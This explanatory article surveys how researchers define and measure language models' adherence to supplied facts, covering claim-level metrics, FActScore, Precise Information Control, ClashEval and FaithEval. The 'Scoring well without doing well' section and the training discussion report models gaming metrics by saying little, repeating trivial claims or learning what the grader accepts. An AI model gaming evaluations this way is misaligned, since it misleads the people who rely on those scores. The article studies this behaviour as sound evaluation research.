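# How reliably language models follow a given set of facts, and how to measure it

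## What it means to follow a given set of facts

A large language model picks up a great deal of information about the world from the text it is trained on. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; *learned knowledge* is a plainer name. Many practical uses depend on information from other sources. For example, a company may give the model its refund policy, or a lawyer may give it a case file, and the model has to answer from that material and treat it as true. The statements that a model must treat as true for a task are its *fact set*, and *adherence* is a response's agreement with the fact set. Researchers also call adherence faithfulness or groundedness.

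Take a fictional clinic that puts a chatbot on its website and gives it a sheet of five facts:

1. The clinic is open Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m.
2. It gives flu shots on Tuesdays and Thursdays only.
3. Patients need an appointment for a flu shot.
4. A flu shot costs $30, but patients aged 65 or over pay nothing.
5. The clinic gives flu shots to patients aged five and over.

A patient writes: "I'm 70. Can I come in for a flu shot on Thursday, and what will it cost me?" A good answer is that Thursday is fine, the patient needs an appointment, and the shot is free.

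To check a response, a reviewer splits it into *claims*, short statements that can each be compared with the sheet. A *contradiction* is a claim that conflicts with the sheet. Quoting this patient a price of $30, for example, contradicts fact 4. An *addition* is a claim that nothing on the sheet supports. If the chatbot gets everything right but also tells the patient to bring an insurance card, that is an addition, even though it may be sensible advice. An *omission* is a required fact that the response leaves out. If the whole response is "Yes, and it's free", the patient turns up on Thursday without an appointment.

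Now the patient asks whether there is parking. The sheet doesn't mention parking, so the chatbot should decline to answer, which is called *abstention*. Answering "Yes, behind the building" would be *over-answering*. The opposite mistake, *over-abstention*, would be to say that the price of a flu shot is unknown when fact 4 gives it. Over-answering is a failure even when the answer happens to be true, which makes it easy to miss. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one context that contains the key information and another that lacks it, and treats a correct answer without that information as a possible sign that the model drew on learned knowledge.

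### Adherence is not truth

Suppose the clinic raised its price to $35 last week and nobody updated the sheet. A chatbot that quotes $30 to a 40-year-old adheres perfectly to the sheet but is wrong. *Factuality* is whether a response agrees with the real world, whatever the fact set contains. A response can also be factual without adhering to the fact set. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers with the correct year, 1998.

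People who study these errors often misunderstand one another because they judge answers by different standards. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering might not. The paper proposes that every evaluation specify three things: the reference world that decides what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for resolving conflicts. A test measures adherence if the reference world is the supplied document, and factuality if it is the real world. A model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

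Whether a model should follow a false fact is a separate question. Testers deliberately include false statements, called *counterfactual facts*, to help show whether an answer came from the fact set or from the model's learned knowledge.

Liu and colleagues recount that "hallucination" first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, then divided hallucinations into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the document, while an *extrinsic* one adds material that can't be inferred from it. Annotators marked up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinated words in 73% to 79% of the summaries from each of four systems. Most of these hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false.

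The journalists' own summaries did no better, with 77% containing something the article didn't support. Journalists add things they already know. Using only what a document says is a special requirement, and people don't meet it by default either.

Later writers kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their meaning. In *HalluLens* (2025), an extrinsic hallucination is text inconsistent with the model's training data, and only intrinsic hallucination concerns the supplied context. So a score for "extrinsic hallucination" may not measure how well a model follows a document, depending on the definition the tester used. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. "Contradiction" and "addition" are less ambiguous, but they match the 2020 terms only roughly,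 because Maynez and colleagues also counted as intrinsic some claims that recombine words from the article into something it neither confirms nor contradicts.

### Two standards, and a gap between them

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give the most careful early definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call their standard "attributable to identified sources". A sentence *s* from a response meets it, given a source *P*, if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

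Raters have to interpret most sentences in context before they can apply this test. In one conversation, for example, "It's free" conveys that a flu shot at this clinic is free for a 70-year-old patient. The procedure therefore has two stages. Raters first see the response without the source and decide whether they can understand it. They then see the source and judge whether it supports *all* of the information in the response, so a single unsupported detail makes the response fail. In an example from the rater instructions, the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and a response with "late 1904" fails.

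Under the instructions, raters must also ignore whether the source is correct, so the standard measures adherence to the source, not factuality. They must also ignore whether the response is relevant to the question. An omission counts against a response only if it makes the rest misleading. If the clinic's chatbot replied "A flu shot is free at your age" and left out Thursday and the appointment, the reply would probably pass.

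*How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, NAACL 2024) defines a model as truly grounded when its response uses all the necessary knowledge in the context and stays within the limits of that knowledge. The paper gives the example of a candidate whose application lists a place at Seoul National University, a feature in a magazine and an Instagram account with more than 100,000 followers. A response that leaves out the magazine feature fails because it omits necessary knowledge, and so undersells the candidate. A response that mentions a YouTube channel also fails, because the channel isn't in the application and the model added it based on a background belief that people popular on Instagram often have one.

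The stricter definition changes results a lot. Many earlier studies checked only whether the response contained the right answer. On that measure, two versions of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored almost the same, with 82% for the base version and 85% for the chat version. On a score that combines the two conditions of Lee and colleagues, the base version got 26 and the chat version got 56. The base model tended to give the answer and then ramble, adding material from its learned knowledge.

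The drawback of the second standard is that somebody has to decide which facts are necessary, and that depends on the question as much as on the sheet. Fact 3 matters more to a patient who wants to "come in" on Thursday than to one who only asks the price. Lee and colleagues had human annotators mark the necessary facts for each question.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) screens for evasive answers as well as unsupported ones. A model asked why a company's revenue fell can reply that the company "faced challenges", which is fully supported but useless. The paper's *graders* first reject responses that don't address the request, then check whether the given facts support the remaining responses. A grader is the person or system that decides whether a response adheres to the facts; a model in this role is often called an LLM judge. The first check catches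 obvious evasion, but a response can pass it and still omit a fact the user needed.

### What a definition has to settle

Both standards leave some decisions to whoever writes the test or deploys the model, including how the model should treat anything the facts don't mention. Suppose a patient asks whether the clinic gives shingles vaccines, and the sheet doesn't mention them. Database designers often adopt the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything absent from the records is false, so the answer would be no. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is unknown, and the chatbot should abstain. Neither assumption is right in general. A train timetable is useless unless people read it as closed, while a one-page sheet about a clinic obviously leaves things out. A sheet can also be closed on one topic and open on another. For example, the word "only" in fact 2 rules out flu shots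 on Mondays but doesn't tell the model whether the clinic gives shingles vaccines.

Researchers who label such claims unknown still disagree about how to penalize them. Liu and colleagues count a response as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is *false* in the reference world. In one of their examples, a model invents a population of two million for Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film. They mark that claim as unknown, so it wouldn't count as a hallucination by itself, but it would fail under the rule of Rashkin and colleagues. The same is true of the claim about the insurance card.

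Whether a model may state consequences of the facts is less contentious. The sheet doesn't mention 70-year-olds, but 70 is over 65, and any sensible definition would allow a chatbot to make that inference. Maynez and colleagues allow anything a reader can infer from the document. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) also accepts any valid deduction that rests entirely on the supplied text, and it checks models' written reasoning one step at a time. It is harder to tell valid deductions from invalid ones that look similar. For example, "Patients need an appointment for a flu shot" does not imply that they can walk in for everything else.

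Checking only the final answer misses many of these slips. In Pham and colleagues' human-annotated test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. They built the set from cases where automated graders had disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases and probably not everyday use.

Cases that depend on common knowledge are less clear. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a response that puts the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy at 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical editions. Even a name can lead to disagreement. In one case, the supporting sentence in the document had only the surname "Mayer" and the response had "John Mayer".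 Ordinary raters passed the response, but the experts did not.

Jacovi and colleagues tell one of their graders not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, would accept added background knowledge in a summary if it is true and improves the summary, though they note that the field had no consensus on this. Whether outside knowledge is acceptable seems to depend on what the response is for. A sports report benefits from some outside detail, but a clinic may not want its chatbot to add medical information that nobody at the clinic has approved, even if it is accurate.

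Finally, the supplied facts may conflict with one another. Suppose the chatbot also receives a poster that lists the flu shot price as $25. The tester first needs a rule for what counts as a conflict. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) count direct contradictions on a core fact and significantly different numbers as conflicts, but not cases where one source is just more detailed or words the same fact differently.

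*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. If one source is out of date, the response should use the newer one and may mention the older. If experts hold opposing views, it should present both neutrally. If a source is wrong, the response should disregard it. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) has a simpler rule. In its example, a memo puts an event on October 28 and a website notice reschedules it to October 29. A response that adopts the memo's date without mentioning the conflict scores 0, and one that reports the conflict scores 1. A response with only the new date would satisfy Cattan and colleagues but would probably score 0 here, since it reports no conflict. For the clinic, reporting both prices looks safer unless the poster is dated.

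### How the facts reach the model

The simplest way to give a model facts is to put them in the prompt, the text it receives along with the question. This works for a five-line sheet but not for a hospital group's 40,000 pages of policies, so developers turn to *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. When a question arrives, a search system picks the passages that seem most relevant and places them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. Cattan and colleagues, for example, took the top ten Google results for most of their questions, cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and kept the windows whose numerical representation best matched that of the question. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work in broadly the same way.

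Retrieval can also fail. If the search misses the page with the price, the model doesn't receive fact 4. Answering "I don't know" is then consistent with every fact it received, but doesn't give the clinic what it needs. A tester has to decide whether the fact set is the whole collection, which tests the entire system, or only the retrieved passages, which tests the model.

The third way is further training, which adjusts the model's parameters until it can state the facts without having them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues describe this as generally inefficient and impractical in many settings. Because the prompt no longer contains the source passage, the tester also has to keep a separate list of the facts and compare responses with it.

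### Why a high average is not enough

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Reliability* is how consistently a model follows the given facts across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations. An average rate can hide most of this variation.

Two chatbots can each answer 90% of the clinic's test questions correctly but differ in consistency. One might always fail on the same tenth of the questions, while the other fails on every question one time in ten. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. This is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The first chatbot scores 1 on every question, and the second scores 0.64. The clinic can find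 the questions the first chatbot fails in an afternoon and route them to a receptionist. With the second, if runs are independent, the chance that twenty patients in a row all get a correct answer to the same question is about 12%.

A model that always quotes the wrong price still gets a perfect consistency score, so the same work also measures robustness and predictability. Robustness is how much of its performance a model keeps when conditions get worse, and predictability is whether users can tell from the model's expressed confidence when to trust it. At a minimum, a test has to repeat each case. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of geographic questions, runs every case several times with different random seeds, because a single response can't show whether a model tends to follow the supplied context or happened to do so once.

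## Tests that supply an explicit list of facts

The most controlled way to measure adherence is to give a model a short list of facts, ask it to write something based on them, and compare the result with the list. The model doesn't have to search for anything, and the tester knows exactly which facts the response is allowed to contain.

### Scoring a response claim by claim

Suppose the clinic asks its chatbot for a notice about flu shots that includes all five facts on the sheet. The chatbot writes:

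> We are open Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., and give flu shots on Tuesdays and Thursdays only. You need an appointment. The shot costs $30, or nothing if you are 65 or over. Children can have it from the age of three. Please bring your insurance card.

A grader first splits the notice into six claims: the opening hours, the flu shot days, the appointment, the price, the minimum age and the insurance card. It then compares each claim with the sheet, which supports the first four. The minimum age contradicts fact 5, and the insurance card is an addition. *Precision* is the share of the response's claims that the fact set supports, here 4/6, or 0.67.

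Next the grader checks whether each fact on the sheet appears in the notice. It finds the first four but not fact 5, because the notice gives the wrong age. *Recall* is the share of the required facts that the response contains, here 4/5, or 0.80. Additions lower precision, omissions lower recall, and a contradiction often lowers both, as the wrong age does here.

*F1* combines the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

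This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect recall can't make up for terrible precision.

The fourth measure, the *error-free rate*, is the share of responses with no errors. It is much stricter than F1. If every notice contained fifty claims and exactly one error, F1 would be about 0.98 and the error-free rate would be zero.

All of these numbers depend on how the grader splits the text into claims. If it counts the price as two claims, one for each age group, precision for the same notice rises to 5/7, or 0.71. Graders also make mistakes at this step, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same grader.

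### FActScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave claim-level scoring its current form, using a unit similar to one that researchers had used to grade summaries. They argued that a sentence is too large to judge as a whole, because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. An all-or-nothing rule like that of Rashkin and colleagues also hides large differences. It gives zero to two biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan, even though Wikipedia supports two-thirds of the claims in one and a tenth of the claims in the other.

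A response's FActScore is its precision, meaning the fraction of its claims that a chosen source supports. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals are excluded. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions.

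Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and freelancers were paid about $4 per biography to check the claims. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, 71%. O'Connor (2025) notes in *Factuality*, a set of university lecture slides, that scores are now much higher.

We can also learn little about adherence from the results for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because these models never received the Wikipedia articles and wrote from learned knowledge. Perplexity's errors are more relevant, since it could have scored 100% by copying the right page. Some were small distortions of the source. For example, Perplexity wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was a league's Pitcher of the Year, when Wikipedia lists him as its Pitcher of the Week.

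### Scoring well without doing well

Each measure rewards some kinds of bad response. The table scores five possible notices from the clinic's chatbot.

| Notice | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice above | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The opening hours and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The notice above, plus four rewordings of the opening hours | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All five facts plus ten invented claims | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
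| The sheet, copied word for word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The easiest way to raise precision is to say very little. Min and colleagues warned about this and recommended reporting how often the model refuses and how many claims it makes alongside its FActScore. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

Training can push a model in the same direction. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that models trained for factual precision tend to give shorter, less detailed answers. Also rewarding detail doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can then give a long, accurate answer that has little to do with the question.

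A model can also get high precision by repeating itself. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for obvious facts about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated in different words. It replied that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league. The paper found that models trained to write this way can easily exceed 80% precision while giving almost no information.

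Their remedy is a filter between the splitting and checking steps. It drops any claim that follows from another it keeps, and weights each remaining claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only trivial facts, such as that the person exists. An optimizer then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight, and only those count towards precision. A simpler precaution is to remove duplicates, which would undo the effect in the third row of the table if the grader recognized the rewordings as duplicates.

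Recall has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by including as many facts as possible. F1 penalizes including too few facts or too many, but it needs a complete list of the required facts, and a model can still get a perfect score by copying that list.

The error-free rate depends on which errors the tester counts. The one-line notice about opening hours passes if only unsupported claims count, and the copied sheet passes even if omissions count too. A harmless reminder about an insurance card also counts as much as a wrong price.

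Precision, recall and F1 have a milder form of that last problem, because they usually weight all facts equally. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a recall score that gives more weight to important facts, using a reference list drawn from retrieved documents.

None of the four measures detects a false impression created by true claims. Suppose a patient had a fever on Monday and a flu shot on Tuesday. A response that mentions the shot before the fever suggests that the shot caused the fever, yet each claim passes by itself. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds a test from texts like this and proposes that graders check the order of events as well as the separate claims.

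### Precise Information Control

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models can stick to a list of facts. The model receives an instruction, such as "Generate a factual biography about Donald Featherstone", and a list of short claims. A second model splits the response into claims and compares them with the list.

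The test has two settings. In the *full* setting, the response must contain every claim on the list and no others, and the score is F1. In the *partial* setting, the model may choose which claims to use but still may not add any, so the score is precision. (The prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) sets a similar all-and-only rule for turning database entries into sentences.)

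The list can't be empty or contain duplicates or contradictions, and it must have enough relevant claims for the model to carry out the instruction. The clinic's sheet meets these conditions for a flu shot notice. Adding the poster that lists the price as $25 would introduce a contradiction.

For the full setting, He and colleagues took existing questions with good long answers and had a model break each answer into claims, so the original answer is always an almost perfect response. For the partial setting, they took the claims from a source document. In one example, an actor asks whether a theater has to supply tea bags in the actor's housing. The list has 35 claims about the contents of the housing, such as colanders and coat hangers, and only one mentions tea.

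The test has eight tasks with about 1,200 prompts in total. The table gives the results for the two strongest commercial models tested. "Score" is F1 for the first six tasks and precision for the last two, and all results are percentages.

| Task | Average claims supplied | GPT-4o score | GPT-4o error-free | Claude 3.5 Sonnet score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of the 183 people from FActScore | 50.5 | 91.9 | 7.7 | 88.8 | 6.6 |
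| Biographies of famous people | 20.1 | 94.0 | 27.0 | 93.1 | 22.5 |
| The same biographies with the wrong name | 20.1 | 74.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| History questions from Reddit | 19.2 | 96.1 | 37.3 | 83.7 | 18.4 |
| Simple explanations from Reddit | 12.5 | 93.9 | 47.3 | 85.8 | 29.5 |
| Questions written by experts | 13.5 | 92.7 | 47.4 | 63.8 | 21.1 |
| Questions about long documents (partial) | 63.5 | 87.4 | 51.3 | 82.0 | 53.3 |
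| Short summaries of BBC articles (partial) | 30.6 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 90.4 | 77.0 |

Across the six full-setting tasks, GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 90.5% but an error-free rate of only 27.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged an F1 of 69.4% and an error-free rate of 16.3%. Ten models with downloadable weights, from the Llama, Tulu, Hermes, Ministral and Qwen families, had error-free rates between 3.6% and 13.8%. Every existing model in the test therefore made at least one error in over 70% of its full-setting outputs.

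Some of these responses invented nothing and missed a perfect F1 only because they left out a fact, so it is inaccurate for He and colleagues to describe them all as hallucinated. In the partial setting, where only unsupported claims count as errors, about a third of GPT-4o's responses failed.

Length explains much of the gap between the high F1 and the low error-free rate, because even a model that is fairly accurate on each claim has many chances to make a mistake in a long response. If each supplied claim independently had a 95% chance of being conveyed correctly, a response with 50 claims would be error-free about 8% of the time, and one with 12 or 13 claims about half the time. GPT-4o's actual rates for lists of those lengths were close to these, at 7.7% and 47%.

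The grader may account for some of the errors too. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split the responses into claims and checked them. A flawless response with 20 claims has to pass 40 checks, 20 in each direction. If the grader wrongly failed one check in a hundred, it would mark about a third of such responses as containing errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that a small grader may make more misjudgments. These affect the error-free rate more than any other measure.

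Claude scored low partly because of how it understood the task. When the prompt included two worked examples, its F1 rose from 69.4% to 81.6% on average and from 63.8% to 90.2% on the experts' questions. GPT-4o hardly changed, although its error-free rate reached 30.4%. Claude's 1% on biographies with the wrong name is a special case because it mostly refused to write them. Without that task, GPT-4o's error-free rate in the full setting averages 33%.

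Larger models usually did better. In the Llama 3 family, however, F1 in the full setting peaked at 70 billion parameters and was lower at 405 billion, while precision in the partial setting kept rising with size. Three 32-billion-parameter models that reason step by step before answering did about as well as ordinary models with 8 billion parameters.

### Training a small model to follow the list

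He and colleagues then trained a model specifically for this task, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had the lowest average F1 in the full setting (69.1%).

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The researchers collected about 4,400 examples from public training sets, including biographies, news summaries and questions about documents, and converted them to the list format. They discarded nearly all examples whose response didn't match its list perfectly, with a slightly looser threshold for biographies. This stage raised F1 to 81.9%.

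The second stage used pairs of better and worse responses. In the clinic example, one notice contains all five facts. To get the other, two facts are deleted from the list at random, and the model from the first stage writes a notice from the remaining three. The second notice omits two facts from the full list, and the first adds two facts to the shortened list. The first is therefore the better response to the full list and the second is the better response to the shortened one, so nobody has to label them by hand. An algorithm called direct preference optimization then adjusts the model to make the better notice more probable relative to the worse one. The second stage used a version of this algorithm that corrects for the length of the responses.

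Each example supplies only one of the two possible pairs. To choose it, they used a reference model to calculate how probable each response is when the model sees only the instruction and none of the facts:

z = σ((log *p*(original) − log *p*(shortened)) / *L*)

Here *p* is the probability of the last *L* tokens of a response (for example, *L* = 20), and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A high *z* suggests that the deleted facts were needed to answer the question. If *z* was above a threshold (0.5 in the full setting), they used the full list and preferred the original response. Otherwise they used the shortened list and preferred the shortened response. This was meant to avoid rewarding responses that match their list but no longer do what the user asked.

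The resulting model reached an average F1 of 91.0%, slightly above GPT-4o. Its error-free rate rose from 3.7% to 28.0%, and its precision in the partial setting rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. The selection rule seems to have helped little, since choosing between the pairs at random gave an F1 of 90.3%. Most of the improvement probably came from the filtered examples and the pairs themselves.

A model could get a perfect score by pasting the list of facts into its response. To check for this, He and colleagues used a separate model to rate how well responses carried out the instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Pasted lists averaged 2.01, responses from the original Llama model 3.75, and those from the trained model 3.92, so the trained model had not simply learned to copy. It did have some trouble keeping its news summaries within 20 to 25 words.

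It also became much more likely to follow false claims. Its F1 on biographies with the wrong name rose from 23.7% to 81.0%, although the training didn't deliberately include such cases. This helps when the list is more up to date than the model's learned knowledge. But He and colleagues warn that the model is more likely to repeat false or harmful statements if someone puts them on the list.

Even after training for this task, the model made at least one recorded error in 72% of full-setting responses. In the partial setting, 52.9% of its responses were error-free, compared with 67.7% of GPT-4o's, although the trained model had higher average precision. Because the training examples went through the same kind of claim-by-claim scoring as the test, some of the gain may come from learning what the grader accepts.

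### From a clean list to real documents

A clean list of facts rules out most of the usual explanations for an error. The search system can't have missed the right page, the facts don't conflict, and in the full setting the model doesn't have to decide which facts matter. If a fact is missing from the response, either the model left it out or the grader made a mistake.

Claims taken from real documents can be irrelevant or repetitive. He and colleagues tested their trained model on such claims, drawn from five retrieved Wikipedia passages, using ambiguous questions with several correct answers. Training on clean lists still helped, raising the share of correct answers included in the responses from 52.5% for the original Llama model to 61.5%. But the share was just 65.9% even on questions for which the passages contained at least one correct answer.

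The list format also leaves out inference. Formally, two claims match only if they are semantically equivalent. "A 70-year-old pays nothing" follows from fact 4 but isn't equivalent to it, so a strict grader could mark it as unsupported. He and colleagues left multi-step logic out of the benchmark, so it tests restating facts more than using them.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from mid-2024, so these results are several generations old. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the same benchmark. The closest recent evidence, from tests with real documents, suggests that additions have become rarer while omissions remain common.

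In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), models answer questions from patients' records, and clinicians have verified which facts each answer needs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest recall, 0.78, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.73 and GPT 5.4 with 0.72, so these models left out about a quarter of the required facts. Precision, the share of stated facts that the question required, ranged from 0.17 to 0.63 across the models. When the researchers checked a sample of responses against the records, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful, so the extra facts were mostly true but not needed.

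*Gavel* (2026) finds a similar pattern in summaries of long legal cases. It scores 12 models against a checklist of facts, and precision is generally higher than recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell from 64% for case files of about 32,000 tokens to 48% for files of about 512,000, while its precision rose slightly. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models explore databases and report what they find. About 1% of GPT-5.2's findings and 4% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's could not have been derived from the data.

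These tests can't show whether a current model would still omit facts from a clean list. A model that omits a diagnosis from a long patient record may never have found it, or may have judged it unimportant. Rerunning the benchmark of He and colleagues would separate these explanations, and they put the cost of grading one model with downloadable weights at under $7.

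## Tests in which the facts contradict what the model has learned

Doctors generally give flu vaccines from the age of six months, and most language models have learned this. The clinic's sheet sets its minimum age at five years. If a parent asks whether the clinic can vaccinate a two-year-old, a "no" from the chatbot almost certainly comes from the sheet, and a "yes" from learned knowledge. If the sheet also said six months, a "yes" could come from either, and a tester couldn't tell which.

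Testers give the model counterfactual facts that contradict what it has learned. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that only such a conflict can distinguish real use of the context from accidental agreement with it. Using false facts also raises the question of whether a model should follow them at all. The main tests differ on this, so a response that raises a model's score on one test can lower it on another.

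### Replacing the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions paired with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer in the passage. One question asks whom the United States fought in World War I. The passage originally said that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the altered version replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". In the paper's example, the model still answers "Germany".

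Software found questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or location, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. People who checked a sample picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals, so poor passages explain some of the models' failures but probably not most of them.

The main measure is the *memorization ratio*:

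M = *p*(original) / (*p*(original) + *p*(substitute))

Here *p*(original) is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the old answer, and *p*(substitute) is the share for which it gives the new one. If a model gives the old answer 20% of the time, the new answer 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The ratio leaves out the other 30%, although those responses don't follow the passage either.

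Longpre and colleagues trained small models to answer questions from passages, then tested them on passages altered to contradict the answers they had learned. A model trained on questions that people had typed into Google rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and it gave the old answer in up to 20% of cases. A model trained on news questions gave the old answer in up to 75%. The share of old answers rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. Training on altered passages nearly eliminated the problem.

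The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, but a model can do that without having known the answer beforehand. If it didn't know the answer, the altered passage contradicts nothing it has learned, and following the passage is easy. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that a low ratio may occur because the model didn't know the original answer.

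A model might also revert to the old answer because it gives little weight to a single altered source. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models several passages for each question. Even when the researchers altered every passage, 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory.

Testers still use substitution because it takes little effort. Ju and colleagues produced 99,094 altered passages this way, mainly as training data. The results can be strange. Replacing "Chicago" with "Amritsar" produced a passage about an actor born in "Amritsar, Illinois" that also mentions the Amritsar White Sox. A model that answers "Chicago" could be ignoring the passage, or it could be using the other details to correct an obvious mistake. In another of the paper's examples, the expected answer is Sri Lanka, but the printed passage still says "the Maldives".

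### Varying the size of the error

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) addressed both weaknesses. They first asked each model 1,294 questions without any document, to find out what it would answer from learned knowledge. They then supplied a document in which the answer was wrong by a controlled amount. For example, they multiplied drug doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved dates by up to a century. They changed a name such as Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

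When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. (Another table in the paper gives half of each figure, apparently because it divides by all the cases and not just these.) When only the document was right, both models used it 90% of the time, so Claude Opus was not just ignoring documents. The test needs both kinds of case, because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score if all the documents were wrong.

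Models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from the truth. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Two tests that use different false facts can therefore give quite different rates of following the document for the same model.

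GPT-4 followed documents less often when prompted to use reasonable judgment than when prompted to adhere strictly to the context. The main results came from a prompt of intermediate strictness, which told the model to answer using the retrieved context.

### FaithEval

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first released in 2024, instead counts a response as correct if it gives the answer that the passage supports, whether or not that answer is true.

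The benchmark has about 4,900 items in three parts. In 2,400 of them, the passage lacks the detail needed to answer, and the model should abstain. In another 1,500, two documents give different answers, and the model should reply "conflict". The GPT-4 models averaged 89% on this part and the small Phi-3 models 6%. However, adding the instruction to look for conflicts to questions with ordinary, consistent documents lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85%.

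The remaining 1,000 or so items are counterfactual. Each starts from a multiple-choice science question for schoolchildren, and a language model writes several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes the magnetic properties of wood and the early shipbuilders who used them, and the expected answer is that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model being tested to use only the information in the context, without warning it that the information is false.

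GPT-4o chose the true answer 96.3% of the time without a passage, but when given a counterfactual passage, it chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages are not hard to understand.

Larger models often did worse. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports scores of 68.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 55.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest score listed, 41.2%, and the small Phi-3-mini had the highest, 75.7%. The paper suggests that larger models rely more on learned knowledge, which fits what Longpre and colleagues found in 2021. Exceptions include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 73.9%, and the larger of two models from the company Cohere, which beat the smaller one.

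A low score on this test may reflect good judgment about science. *HalluLens* calls the test particularly demanding because developers currently prioritize accuracy about the real world. The scoring is also crude. A response passes if it mentions the expected answer, so "the passage claims wood is magnetic, which is false" would apparently pass.

### Checking a passage and trusting it

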